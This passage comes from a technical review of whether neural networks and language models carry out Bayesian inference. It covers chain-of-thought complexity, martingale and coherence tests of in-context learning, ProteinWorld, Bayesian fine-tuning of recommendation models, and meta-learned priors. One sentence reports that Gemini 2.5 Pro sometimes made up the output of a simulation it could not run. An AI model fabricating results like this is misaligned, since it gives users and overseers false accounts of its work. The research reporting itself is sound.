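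| Steps written for an input of length n | What a transformer of fixed depth can compute |
|---|---|
| None, or about log n | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Any process with a fixed, finite set of states and definite moves, including the cups |
| T | Anything that a Boolean circuit with T gates can compute |

A short chain adds so little because it has few possible texts. For n = 1,000 swaps, a chain of log₂ n symbols is about ten symbols long. With two options per symbol, ten symbols can form only 1,024 texts, and a parallel circuit could try them all at once. A chain of 1,000 such symbols has about 10³⁰¹ possible texts, too many to try.

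Adding layers to a network can sometimes replace written-out steps. Yehudai and colleagues show that a transformer with about one layer per level of the tree can answer the question in a single pass, because it handles all the parts at one level together. In the networks that Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained on trees, later layers similarly encoded higher levels. A transformer that uses a chain of thought needs fewer layers but has to write its symbols one at a time.

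All these theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Hu and colleagues provide some evidence about training. They found that feeding a transformer's output back to it as input at regular intervals reduced its errors and let shallow networks handle longer sequences, though training took longer.

Written steps also do not make hard problems easy. A chain whose length is polynomial in n can solve only problems that a conventional computer can solve in polynomial time. If satisfiability is as hard as most theorists believe, the host with 300 guests may need a chain too long to write.

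#### One guess or many

When the hidden state is uncertain, the model's prediction depends on what it writes. Yang and colleagues prove that a network with no attention layers can match any hidden Markov model if it writes each hidden state along with each visible symbol, since the next state depends only on the current one. But the hidden states it writes are guesses. In the two-state process, after a single "1", the correct probability of another "1" is 0.641. The network predicts 0.8 if it writes the first state and 0.3 if it writes the second. Its predictions come close to 0.641 only when averaged over many guesses, 68% of them for the first state.

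The number of possible hidden histories usually grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, so Yang and colleagues sample some of them instead of summing over all of them. They show that the sampling error depends on how closely the samples follow the posterior, and that it disappears if they follow it exactly. In one of their examples, a baby looks up and sees a cat asleep on the sofa. Most paths the baby might have imagined in advance don't end on the sofa, so they don't help the baby work out how the cat moved. Paths imagined with the knowledge that the cat ended up on the sofa are much more informative.

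A model could avoid sampling by writing down the belief, 0.682, and updating it with each symbol. This is practical for a few hidden states but not for billions of possibilities. A model that writes a single line of reasoning and then answers has in effect taken one sample, so its answer may be too confident unless it also includes alternatives in its reasoning. Whether written reasoning improves the probabilities that language models give is an empirical question.

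### Writing the model down

A network can also write out a structured model and leave the inference to other software. Here is the garden as a probabilistic program, a program that makes random choices:

```
rain      = true with probability 0.2
sprinkler = true with probability 0.3
wet grass = true with probability 1 if both, 0.9 if one, 0 if neither
observe:    wet grass is true
question:   is rain true?
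```

An inference engine is software that computes the posterior for any program in such a language. The simplest kind runs the program many times and discards the runs that conflict with the observations. About 4,020 of 10,000 runs would have wet grass, and about 1,860 of those would have rain, which gives the familiar 46%.

Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, built a system in which a language model reads a description of a situation, retrieves background knowledge that seems relevant and writes a small probabilistic program for that situation. An inference engine then uses the program to calculate the answers. They tested the system on short stories about sporting events, some with details that a model's designer could not have anticipated. Its judgements were closer to people's than those of the same language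 model on its own, whether the language model answered directly or reasoned in writing first.

The comparison was with human judgements, which are not always the correct posteriors. The result still supports a division of labour between the two traditions of 2010. The designers built in a language for models and an engine for inference, but no model of any sport. A network trained on text supplied the knowledge of which causes matter. Such a system also has a simple way to learn from a sentence, which Griffiths and colleagues thought networks lacked. If someone says that a neighbour wet the lawn with a hose, the language model only has to change the line about the grass.

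However, the engine can reason only about the variables in the program. If the language model leaves out the sprinkler, exact inference will give a precise answer to the wrong problem. The hardness results also apply to the engine. If 20 independent observations each have a 50% chance, only about one run in a million matches them all. Better engines waste fewer runs, but none can be fast for every program unless NP-hard problems have fast solutions.

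A language model that can write the garden program doesn't necessarily use anything like it when it answers directly. The program is separate from the model, and the engine would give the same result if a person had written it.

### Program-like puzzles

For years, researchers who thought that reasoning needs explicit programs pointed to ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. A typical rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow, which is easy to write as a short program but hard to learn from three examples by gradually adjusting weights.

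The original puzzles are no longer hard for the best systems. In December 2024, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reported that a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on unpublished puzzles, and 87.5% when it used about 170 times as much computation.

These scores refute the prediction that systems built on large neural networks would remain unable to solve such puzzles. They support only the claim about outputs, the most modest of the three in the first section. A system could get the same score by writing and testing programs, by reasoning in words, or through some internal process unlike either. The scores also don't measure what a single pass through the network can compute, because o3 writes a long chain of thought before it answers.

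## Whether large language models update beliefs as probability theory requires

For coin flips and hidden Markov models, researchers can calculate the exact Bayesian answer and compare a network's output with it. They can't do this for a language model reading an ordinary prompt, because nobody knows the process that produced its training text. They can still check whether the model's answers are consistent with each other, or give it a constructed task with a known answer. Much of this work responds to a 2021 explanation of in-context learning.

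### Inferring what kind of document this is

Given "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", OpenAI's GPT-3 completed "Marie Curie was" with "Polish", although nobody had explicitly trained it to learn from examples. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that this ability comes from predicting documents. A document usually keeps to one subject and format, which they call its concept. To predict the later sentences of a biography, a model has to infer from the earlier ones that the text is a biography. The same inference can identify what a list of examples has in common. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits Xie, Liang and colleagues as the first to interpret in-context learning this way.

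In their theory, each concept sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, and each document comes from one concept drawn from a prior. As with the coins, the ideal prediction is an average. Each concept's prediction is weighted by that concept's posterior probability given the prompt.

The difficulty is that prompts don't look like documents. A biography might move from a nationality to an occupation, but rarely from "German" to another person's name, as a prompt does. Suppose an example about nationalities is five times as probable under the right concept as under a rival one about occupations, but the jump to a new name is only half as probable. Each further example then multiplies the odds of the right concept by 2.5, so four multiply them by about 39. If the jump were only a tenth as probable, each example would halve the odds, and a longer prompt would make the prediction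 worse.

Xie and colleagues proved that if the evidence in each example outweighs the error from these jumps, the ideal predictor's top answer becomes optimal as the number of examples grows. Longer examples also help, because the inputs contain evidence about the concept too. They also trained small transformers and LSTMs on synthetic documents generated this way. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, and in-context learning depended on the training documents having concepts. Larger networks learned better in context than smaller ones with the same training loss, which the theory doesn't explain.

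The theorem is about an ideal predictor of documents generated by hidden Markov models. It explains how in-context learning could arise from next-word prediction, but it isn't evidence that GPT-3 works this way.

### A prediction that should not drift

To test whether a large language model updates its beliefs as probability theory requires, researchers have to decide what counts as a belief. Suppose a model reads ten coin tosses, seven of them heads. Researchers can ask for the probability of another head and use the model's stated probability, which may be "67%". They can also use the token probability that its output layer assigns to "heads" as the next word, or record only its choice, such as which side it bets on. These three measures can disagree, so a result about one doesn't automatically apply to the others.

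Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, devised a test that needs no access to the model's prior. After seeing seven heads in ten tosses, a learner with a uniform prior over the coin's bias gives the next toss a 0.667 probability of heads. If the learner generates the eleventh toss itself using this probability, its probability of heads on the twelfth becomes 9/13 (0.692) after a head or 8/13 (0.615) after a tail. The average, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is 0.667 × 0.692 + 0.333 × 0.615 = 0.667, the same as before the eleventh toss.

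The average has to stay the same because the learner has found out nothing new about the coin. A learner that moved to 0.75 after its own head and 0.60 after its own tail would average 0.70, so it would have become more confident of heads without any new evidence. In general, if z₁ to zₙ are the tosses seen so far, the test requires

p(zₙ₊₁ = heads | z₁, …, zₙ) = p(zₙ₊ₖ = heads | z₁, …, zₙ)

for every k. Mathematicians call a quantity whose expected future value equals its present value a martingale.

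Falck and colleagues use the example of a drug trial to show why this matters in practice. A company has results for 50 of 100 patients and uses a language model to generate the other 50, to help decide whether to stop the trial early. If the model's predictions drift as its own output is added to its input, the forecast for a patient depends on whether that patient's result is generated first or last.

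They tested Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models on coin tosses, numbers from a bell curve, and short texts about patients with a symptom and a disease. The test used sampled outputs, so it measured the models' token probabilities only indirectly. Given 50 real coin tosses, most models passed when they generated 25 more. The main exception was GPT-4, which failed for coins with biases of 0.3 and 0.5. When the models generated 100 tosses, more of them drifted. In the main test with numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on the patient texts.

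A second check measured uncertainty by how much the frequency of heads varied between generated continuations. This variation should shrink as the model sees more real tosses. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, it shrank more slowly than for a Bayesian learner, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident after only a few tosses.

Falck and colleagues conclude that they have falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian, but their results are good evidence only for a narrower claim, that the models did not treat the tosses as draws from one fixed coin. The test assumes that the order of the data doesn't matter. After a single "1", an ideal observer of the two-state process used earlier to introduce belief states gives the next symbol a 0.641 chance of being "1", the one after that 0.623, and symbols far in the future 0.55. This observer follows Bayes' rule exactly but fails the test, because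 it knows the hidden state may change. The results therefore don't rule out Bayesian inference about text in general, where order usually matters, and Xie and colleagues' theory is about sequences of that sort. Failing the test is still a problem in a drug trial, where the order of the patients is irrelevant.

The long continuations are also weaker evidence than the short ones because small errors accumulate, as Falck and colleagues point out. If a model had a 1% chance of an error at each toss, 22% of 25-toss continuations and 63% of 100-toss continuations would contain one. Passing the test would also be weak evidence that a model updates its beliefs correctly, because a model that always gave heads a probability of 0.5, whatever it had read, would never drift.

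#### Answering the same question repeatedly

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the test to something closer to ordinary use. They asked two open models, with seven and eight billion parameters, to answer a multiple-choice question repeatedly, with the earlier answers left in the context. Because the question had only a few possible answers, the researchers could read the exact token probabilities instead of estimating them from samples.

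The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues reduced the early drift by starting the list with five "seed" answers that the model had given when asked the question separately. They also fine-tuned the models so that their early probabilities matched their later ones. Training on questions from one benchmark, CommonsenseQA, also reduced drift on the two others they tested.

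The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's results on CommonsenseQA. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, so lower is better.

| How the model answered | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 78% | 0.107 |
| Repeatedly | 50% | 0.127 |
| Repeatedly, after five seed answers | 78% | 0.197 |
| After fine-tuning, with five seed answers | 77% | 0.067 |

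Without seeds, the model settled on answers much less accurate than its first response to the plain question. Seed answers restored accuracy, perhaps because they showed the model its earlier answers, but made calibration worse. Fine-tuning then improved calibration on this benchmark but made it slightly worse for the seeded version on another. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be consistent with itself and still be badly calibrated.

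### Coherence and scale

Self-generated answers contain no new evidence, so the martingale test says little about how a model responds when it does learn something. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, measured this using a form of Bayes' rule that compares two hypotheses:

log posterior odds − log prior odds = log likelihood ratio

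One of their cases is about a speaker's favourite author. They measured the token probabilities of "William Shakespeare" and "Jane Austen" after "My favourite author is" to get the prior odds. They added the evidence that the speaker prefers reading social observers and measured the same names again to get the posterior odds. For the likelihoods, they reversed the order and measured the probability of the phrase about social observers after each author's name. Each measurement used a separate run of the model.

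Suppose the prior odds are 3 to 1 for Shakespeare, and the phrase is four times as probable after Austen's name as after Shakespeare's. The posterior odds should then be 4 to 3 for Austen. If the model only doubles the odds for Austen, its posterior odds are still 3 to 2 for Shakespeare. On a logarithmic scale, it has made half the update it should have.

Imran and colleagues made 6,460 such comparisons for each model, across ten categories. The models came from five families and had only been pretrained, not trained to follow instructions. The main measure is the correlation between the models' updates and those Bayes' rule required. The slope shows how large the updates were, with 1 as the correct value. The table compares a smaller and a larger model from each family.

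| Family | Parameters (billions) | Correlation | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 and 1.61 | 0.48 and 0.60 | 0.35 and 0.33 |
| Pythia | 0.21 and 12.0 | 0.51 and 0.68 | 0.34 and 0.40 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 and 10.3 | 0.59 and 0.69 | 0.30 and 0.35 |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 and 8.0 | 0.66 and 0.74 | 0.38 and 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 and 14.8 | 0.67 and 0.74 | 0.39 and 0.48 |

Coherence rose with model size in every family, except that the largest GPT-2 model was less coherent than the second largest. Across all the models, coherence correlated strongly with the logarithm of the number of parameters (r = 0.906). It also rose with scores on four of six standard benchmarks.

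The slopes, however, show that every model moved less than half as far as its own likelihoods required. The correlation doesn't reflect this, since a model that made every update at a tenth of the correct size would have a perfect correlation. Imran and colleagues don't know why the updates were too small, but the shortfall was larger when the evidence phrase was less probable, so the measure may be part of the problem. The probability of "social observers" depends on the wording as well as on what the phrase implies about the author, and a larger model may simply be better at judging both.

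They also did not run the method on untrained networks, which would show how much coherence it finds where there is none. An earlier study by Fluri and colleagues found no improvement in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Imran and colleagues suspect this was because the study measured the size of errors, which may penalise models that make more confident predictions. Their own results, from a workshop paper, cover base models with up to about 15 billion parameters. These results are reasonable evidence of a trend among small models, but little evidence about the much larger ones people now use.

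### Comparison with an exact answer

An update can be coherent with a model's own likelihoods and still be incorrect, because the likelihoods may be wrong. Checking the update requires an outside reference, which for real events can be a crowd of forecasters, though the crowd may be wrong too. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) describes EvolveCast, a test that compares the change in a model's stated probability after a news item with the change in the community's forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site.

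In their October preprint *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) used an invented world instead. Their game, ProteinWorld, has eight classes of protein and six experiments for telling them apart. The prompt contains the prior probability of each class, the exact probability of each result given each class, and the results so far. The model then outputs its posterior. A program applies Bayes' rule to the same information, so any difference between the two posteriors must come from the updating. They also used Twenty Questions with animals, where the reference posterior was calculated from the model's own likelihoods, as it was for Imran and colleagues.

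The researchers first checked whether the models' stated probabilities were consistent. If a model gives a bill a 60% chance of passing in one conversation and a 50% chance of failing in another, someone could sell it a $1 bet on each outcome for a total of $1.10 and pay out only $1 whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. When the researchers asked related questions in separate conversations, most sets of answers were inconsistent in this way. In a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent in 10% of cases and Gemma 4 31B in one of 30. The models could follow the rules of probability when they could see their earlier answers, but their answers in separate conversations did not come from one stable set of beliefs.

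Without written reasoning, the probabilities from all five models in the main test diverged substantially from the exact posterior after only a few experiments. The errors also affected what the models chose to investigate. By the end, the probability they gave the true answer was at least 30 percentage points lower than that given by a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments.

The three models with a reasoning option came close to zero divergence on the simple version of ProteinWorld when reasoning was switched on. Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian program throughout, and its updates in Twenty Questions were mostly consistent for up to ten questions. The remaining errors on ProteinWorld were mainly arithmetic mistakes. These results are what we would expect if the difficulty is fitting a long calculation into a single pass, as the previous section discussed.

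A harder version needs simulation because its likelihoods have no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for simulation without a hint, but it could not run one and sometimes made up the output. When it was able to run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and its divergence fell nearly to zero.

These results are strong evidence that language models can carry out Bayesian calculations when they can write out the steps. They are weaker evidence of a learned probabilistic model, because the prompt supplied the whole generative model and the training text contains many explanations of Bayes' rule. A person could do the same calculations by looking up the formula. The models did badly without written steps, a condition that more directly tests what the network itself has learned to compute.

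#### A wrong belief or a wrong decision

A model can make a bad choice because its probability is wrong or because it misuses a correct one. Sun, Wang and colleagues separated these causes by asking models to state probabilities and make choices in separate conversations (*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, preprint, September 2026).

Suppose a false alarm carries a loss of 3 and a missed case a loss of 7, so raising the alarm is best when the probability of a case is above 0.3. The true probability is 0.4. The model's stated probability is 0.2, but it raises the alarm. Acting on the stated probability would have meant no alarm and an average loss of 0.4 × 7 = 2.8, compared with 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 for raising the alarm. Sun and colleagues would record a belief loss of 1.0 and a decision error of −1.0. These sum to zero, so checking only the model's choice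 would miss the error in its stated probability.

Researchers showed models tables of past cases and asked about a new one. With at most one feature per case, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning made no errors that affected a decision, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini 3 models also scored perfectly with high reasoning effort. With five features, wrong probabilities became the main source of loss. Some of these probabilities may have been reasonable answers to an ambiguous problem, because the loss fell when the researchers scored them under a different rule for combining features.

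GPT-5.5 without reasoning had a different problem, choosing the best action only 87% to 90% of the time even when the researchers gave it the probability.

### Training on the answers of an ideal assistant

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Language Models Perform Implicit Bayesian Inference over User Preference States?* that Gemma 2's performance did not improve as it received more information about what a user wanted. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, models that haven't been trained to update their beliefs often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

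The same researchers tried a remedy in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025, later published in *Nature Communications*). In their main task, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a user in each of five rounds, then learns which one the user preferred. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. A user who picks an expensive direct flight over a cheap one with two stops probably cares more about stops than price. A Bayesian program keeps a probability for every possible set of preferences, updates it after each round and recommends the flight with the highest expected value to the user.

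The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a language model on this program's recommendations, including the wrong ones, and another on the flights users preferred. Training on the program's recommendations worked better. They report that the models also generalised the skill to new domains.

Imitating a fallible program works better than learning from users' true choices, probably because the program's less noisy answers are easier to learn from. In the first round, the program's recommendation depends only on what the assistant can know, while the user's choice also depends on preferences the assistant has not yet had a chance to discover. The log-loss argument implies that users' true choices should be enough to learn the correct probabilities, just as single coin tosses were, but it describes the best possible network, and fine-tuning is limited.

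#### What the fine-tuned models compute

In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, an October 2026 preprint, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues measured these models' choices, the token probabilities of the three flight numbers, and the beliefs about preferences that linear probes could recover from the activations. Most of their results are for Gemma 2 9B.

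The model trained on the Bayesian program's answers agreed with the program in 84% of cases, compared with 69% for the model trained on true choices. The original model was close to the chance level of 33%. This measure favours the model trained on the program's answers, but that model's errors suggest that it learned more than the program's top choices. When it was wrong, it gave the program's second choice an average probability of 52% and the third choice 17%, compared with 48% and 26% for the model trained on true choices. Changing the order of the earlier rounds did not significantly change either model's agreement with the program, which is the desired result when the user's preferences stay fixed.

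Probes recovered beliefs about the user from the middle layers of both fine-tuned models, more accurately in the Bayesian-trained one. To test whether the models used these beliefs, Tsvilodub and colleagues blended in activations typical of a user with a particular preference. A model that used its beliefs should change its recommendation exactly when the Bayesian program would. The Bayesian-trained model did this with a balanced accuracy of 0.77, while the other scored 0.52, close to chance. The edit covered 33 positions and eight layers, because changing a single position and layer had no effect. The blended activations could also have carried information other than the preference, so this is only moderately strong evidence that the model uses the belief itself.

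Another test applied the Bayesian program's formula for choosing a flight to the beliefs decoded from each model. With the Bayesian-trained model's beliefs, the formula agreed with the full Bayesian program 86% of the time, compared with 84% for the model's own choices. With the beliefs of the model trained on true choices, it agreed 78% of the time, compared with 69%. So the model trained on true choices contained information about the user that it did not fully use, while the Bayesian-trained model was limited mainly by the quality of its beliefs.

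It also seems to have combined the evidence from several rounds at once. Agreement fell to 56% when the researchers restricted attention so that each round could only update the previous belief, but only to 68% under a different restriction that let the final step gather evidence directly from all the rounds. This resembles the one-layer networks trained on Mess3, which computed each belief from the symbols without using earlier beliefs, although in this case both restrictions lowered agreement considerably.

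Sun and colleagues found a similar gap between beliefs and choices when they trained an eight-billion-parameter model with rewards instead of example answers. When they rewarded accurate probabilities, the probabilities improved, but decisions made in a separate conversation improved much less. Rewarding good decisions improved the decisions but left the stated probabilities almost as inaccurate as before. Much of this improvement in decisions disappeared if the model had to state a probability first, which suggests that it had learned to choose actions directly from the evidence. Splitting the training between the two rewards improved both the probabilities and the decisions.

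The evidence on transfer is mixed. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested only flight recommendations, so their account of how the model uses its beliefs may not apply to other kinds of inference. Sun and colleagues' improvements carried over to costs not seen in training and, for the methods that rewarded decisions, to a version of the task that added a third option, to defer. But they trained a separate version of the model for each of their three domains (synthetic tables, hail forecasts and clinical notes) and did not test whether a model trained on one domain worked on another.

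## Experiments that tell learned structure from built-in structure

The flight-recommending model in the previous section combined a transformer, weights pretrained on ordinary text and the answers of a Bayesian program, so its success doesn't show how much each contributed. To find out where a generalisation comes from, researchers have to change one source of bias and hold the others fixed.

Experiments can't remove every built-in bias, because a learner with none wouldn't generalise. Suppose 16 objects differ in colour, shape, size and pattern, with two options for each, and a teacher says which of them belong to a concept. There are 65,536 ways to label the 16 objects. After 15 labels, two remain possible, one that includes the last object and one that excludes it. A learner that gave every labelling the same weight would have to guess the last label. A learner can do better only if it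 favours some labellings in advance, such as those that fit a short rule like "red and striped".

Experiments can test whether a bias came from the architecture, the initial weights or the data. The wind-tunnel experiments compared architectures and the orbit-prediction experiments compared context lengths, but neither compared random with meta-learned initial weights.

### Four architectures, two kinds of initial weights

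Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, varied both architecture and initial weights. They compared multilayer perceptrons, LSTMs, transformers and convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole image. Each network started learning new tasks from either random or meta-learned weights. The meta-learning procedure trains a copy of the network for one step on a task, tests the copy, and then adjusts the original weights so that the next copy will do better after one step. Bencomo and colleagues meta-trained 430 models this way.

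One task was to learn concepts over 16 objects like those above. With five labelled objects and random initial weights, accuracy after 200 training steps ranged from 64% to 73%, depending on the architecture and on whether the input was a picture or a string of bits. With meta-learned weights, accuracy was 82% to 86% after a single step. With 15 labelled objects, meta-learning reduced the spread from five percentage points to one. Very different architectures can therefore have nearly the same bias. Here the bias came from the data, since a probabilistic grammar of logical rules had generated the training concepts.

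Differences between architectures were more persistent in a second task, which was to recognise handwritten characters from unfamiliar alphabets. The network saw five examples of each of 20 characters, so random guessing would be right 5% of the time.

| Architecture | Random weights, 200 steps | Meta-learned weights, one step | Meta-learned on ancient alphabets only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 74% | 95% | 90% |
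| Transformer | 12% | 90% | 55% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 29% | 75% | 60% |
| LSTM | 8% | 26% | 11% |

Meta-learning brought the transformer close to the convolutional network, whose filters suit images, but the LSTM remained as far behind as before. When the training alphabets were less like the test alphabets, the convolutional network lost the least accuracy, because its built-in assumption about images still helped even though the meta-training data did not.

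The third task shows that a learned bias can also hurt. The networks were given noisy examples of the remainders when numbers from 0 to 99 are divided by a fixed number, and had to predict the rest. Those meta-trained on divisors from 1 to 20 all failed on divisors from 21 to 40. Even with an example for every number from 0 to 99, they did worse than the same architectures trained for ten steps from random weights. For LSTMs that took bits as input, the mean squared error was 113 starting from meta-learned weights and 22 starting from random ones. In the cases that Bencomo and colleagues plotted, the LSTM produced curves like those for the training divisors, despite clear evidence against them. The coin predictor that allowed only biases of 0.5 and 0.8 had the same problem with a coin whose bias was 0.7.

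They conclude that architecture is a weak constraint compared with initial weights, except when a task lies far outside the meta-training data. But their procedure also learned a separate step size for every weight, so part of the effect they attribute to initial weights may come from the learning rule.

### Distilling a Bayesian prior

If initial weights can hold a bias, a researcher could try to choose that bias. McCoy and Griffiths (2023) tried this with a preference for simple languages in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, later published in *Nature Communications*. Their benchmark was the explicit Bayesian learner from Yang and Piantadosi's *One model for the learning of language* (2022). That learner searches for short programs that could have generated the strings in its input.

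Suppose such a learner sees A, AA and AAA. One hypothesis is a rule that allows any number of As, with each extra A half as likely as the last, so it gives these three strings a probability of 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/64. Another is a list of exactly these strings, each equally likely, which gives them a probability of 1/27. The list fits the data better. But suppose it takes eight more symbols to write down than the rule, and each symbol halves the prior probability. The prior odds are then 256 to 1 for the rule, and the posterior odds are 108 to 1. The preference for short definitions therefore leads the learner to accept AAAA as well.

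McCoy and Griffiths transferred a preference of this kind in three steps, then tested the result.

1. They wrote a probabilistic grammar that combines primitives, such as "one after the other", "either" and "repeat", into definitions of artificial languages. Short definitions are more probable.
2. They sampled 25,000 languages from the grammar, and strings from each language.
3. For each language, a copy of an LSTM trained on between 10 and 200 strings and took a test on 1,000 strings. The procedure then adjusted the original weights so that another copy would learn the language better.
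4. They gave the finished network between 1 and 10,000 strings from each of 56 languages that it had not met before.

The score compared the network's 25 most probable strings with those of the true language. To reach a given score, the meta-trained network needed about as many examples as the Bayesian learner, while an ordinary LSTM needed about ten times as many. The two networks had the same architecture and learned each new language by the same procedure, so the difference must come from their initial weights. The meta-trained network took at most 2.5 minutes per language, while the Bayesian learner took between one minute and seven days.

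Both the training procedure and the data mattered. When McCoy and Griffiths pretrained a network on the same 25,000 languages combined into one large dataset, it did much worse. The method also worked less well with transformers than with LSTMs.

The network and the Bayesian learner it was compared with had different priors. In a sample from Yang and Piantadosi's prior, 94% of the languages contained only one string, which would teach a network very little, so McCoy and Griffiths used different primitives to generate the training languages. The Bayesian learner did worse with the new primitives, and they compared their network with the original version. The results therefore show similar data efficiency under two priors, but not that the network reproduced the prior that generated its training languages.

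McCoy and Griffiths then trained both kinds of LSTM on 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to children, far more than the Bayesian learner can handle. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for each word. Meta-training lowered perplexity only from 19.75 to 19.67 with all the data, but from 57.4 to 51.2 with a small network and a thirty-second of the data. The meta-trained network was better at sentences with repeated structure, such as "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue". A transferred bias should produce this benefit, because "repeat" was one of the primitives.

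### Counting or simplicity

Meta-training on simple languages could help a network learn other languages without giving it a preference for simplicity. For example, a network has to count to learn that a string of As must be followed by an equal number of Bs. If its initial weights contain something close to a counter, it needs fewer examples to learn any language that requires counting.

Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) tested this explanation in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*. They created 5,000 languages with definitions of up to 100 bits, then meta-trained some LSTMs mostly on the simple ones and others mostly on the complex ones. If networks acquire the prior of their training languages, those trained mostly on complex languages should prefer complexity and therefore generalise badly. But both groups learned new languages about equally well, and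 much better than networks without meta-training.

They also meta-trained networks on a single language. The letters changed at random between episodes, so a network could reuse only the pattern. Training on a language that requires counting, such as ABC, AABBCC, AAABBBCCC, helped as much as training on the 5,000 languages. Training on a language that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise, such as A, AA, AAA, gave little benefit. A Bayesian learner that put all its prior probability on one language could not have learned the others.

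Goodale and colleagues also gave the same meta-training to a GRU, a recurrent network that resembles the LSTM but, according to earlier work, cannot learn counters. The meta-training did not improve its performance.

These results are good evidence against the claim that the networks copied a simplicity prior. The evidence for counters is less direct, because Goodale and colleagues didn't look for counters in the hidden layers, and GRUs might be harder to meta-train for some other reason. The researchers also point out that their "complex" languages were of medium complexity, so a network trained on more complex ones might still have done badly. The single-language training also tested each copy on longer strings than it had learned from, which may explain part of the benefit.

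The two explanations are more similar than the papers' titles suggest. A network with a ready-made counter has an inductive bias, because it will find a counting rule before it finds a long list of exceptions. Goodale and colleagues accept that meta-learning may create a prior, but they say it would depend on the architecture and need not match the distribution of training languages.

Tenenbaum and McCoy (2026), in *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks*, found more direct evidence of reusable parts. Their simplest languages alternate two numbers, such as "5 42 5 42". Transformers that started from meta-learned weights learned a new pair in one training step, while those that started from random weights had barely begun to learn it after five. Tenenbaum and McCoy then took all the weights of a network trained on the pair (1, 5), added those of a network trained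 on (2, 6) and subtracted those of one trained on (2, 5). The resulting network worked for (1, 6) without any training on that pair. Across 100 such sums, the new networks were almost perfect. The method was much less reliable when the original networks had started from random or ordinarily pretrained weights.

Meta-learning had therefore arranged the weights so that learning the first number and learning the second changed them almost independently. In a harder family of languages, which also varied the gaps after the two numbers, ten LSTMs with the same architecture and training data did not all end up with the same arrangement. Three tracked the first gap and the total, five tracked the two gaps separately, and two fitted none of the patterns tested. Within each family the languages were about equally simple, so these experiments could not have detected a preference for simplicity.

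### Whether a starting point is a prior

*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Tarshish and colleagues, August 2026) objects to the word "prior" because a Bayesian prior affects which hypothesis is best, while meta-learning only changes where the search begins.

A network with a single weight shows how a learned starting point differs from a Bayesian prior. Suppose meta-learning sets the weight to 2, a weight of 3 fits the data from a new task best, and each training step removes a fifth of the remaining distance. After five steps the weight is 2.67. A Bayesian learner with a prior centred on 2, counting half as much as the data, would also choose 2.67. But after 50 steps the network's weight is 3.00 and the starting point has almost no effect, whereas the Bayesian learner would stay at 2.67 however long it computed.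 Stopping early can therefore imitate a prior, and in 2018 Grant and colleagues proved a version of this for linear regression. Well and colleagues argue that the proof doesn't extend to LSTMs learning languages, and that the method doesn't determine when to stop.

McCoy and Griffiths trained their networks on each new language for 6 to 15 passes through the data. When Well and colleagues continued training for about 50 more passes, the error on new strings rose while the error on the training strings fell. The effect was clearest for languages with many different strings, where memorising the examples helps least.

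They also questioned the score. In the language of As followed by equally many Bs, the 25 most frequent strings have between 1 and 25 As, so the score can't reveal a failure on longer strings. They retrained one of McCoy and Griffiths' published networks on this language and tested how many As a string could have before the network failed to predict its end correctly.

| Training strings | Most As in a training string | Score on frequent strings | Correct up to |
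|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.68 | 51 As |
| 100 | 9 | 0.84 | 39 As |
| 1,000 | 16 | 1.00 | 38 As |
| 10,000 | 25 | 1.00 | 42 As |
| 100,000 | 37 | 1.00 | 45 As |

The Bayesian learner needed only 1,000 strings to find the exact rule, which works for any number of As. The network did not find it, and a hundred times as much data hardly helped. The log-loss argument partly explains this, since only about one string in five million has more than 38 As.

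But the table also shows more generalisation than the word "overfitting" suggests. After training on ten strings with at most four As, the network could match up to 51. Those strings could hardly have taught it to count that far, so the ability must have been largely present in the initial weights. This result fits Goodale and colleagues' explanation better than the idea that the network faithfully copied the Bayesian prior or simply memorised the strings.

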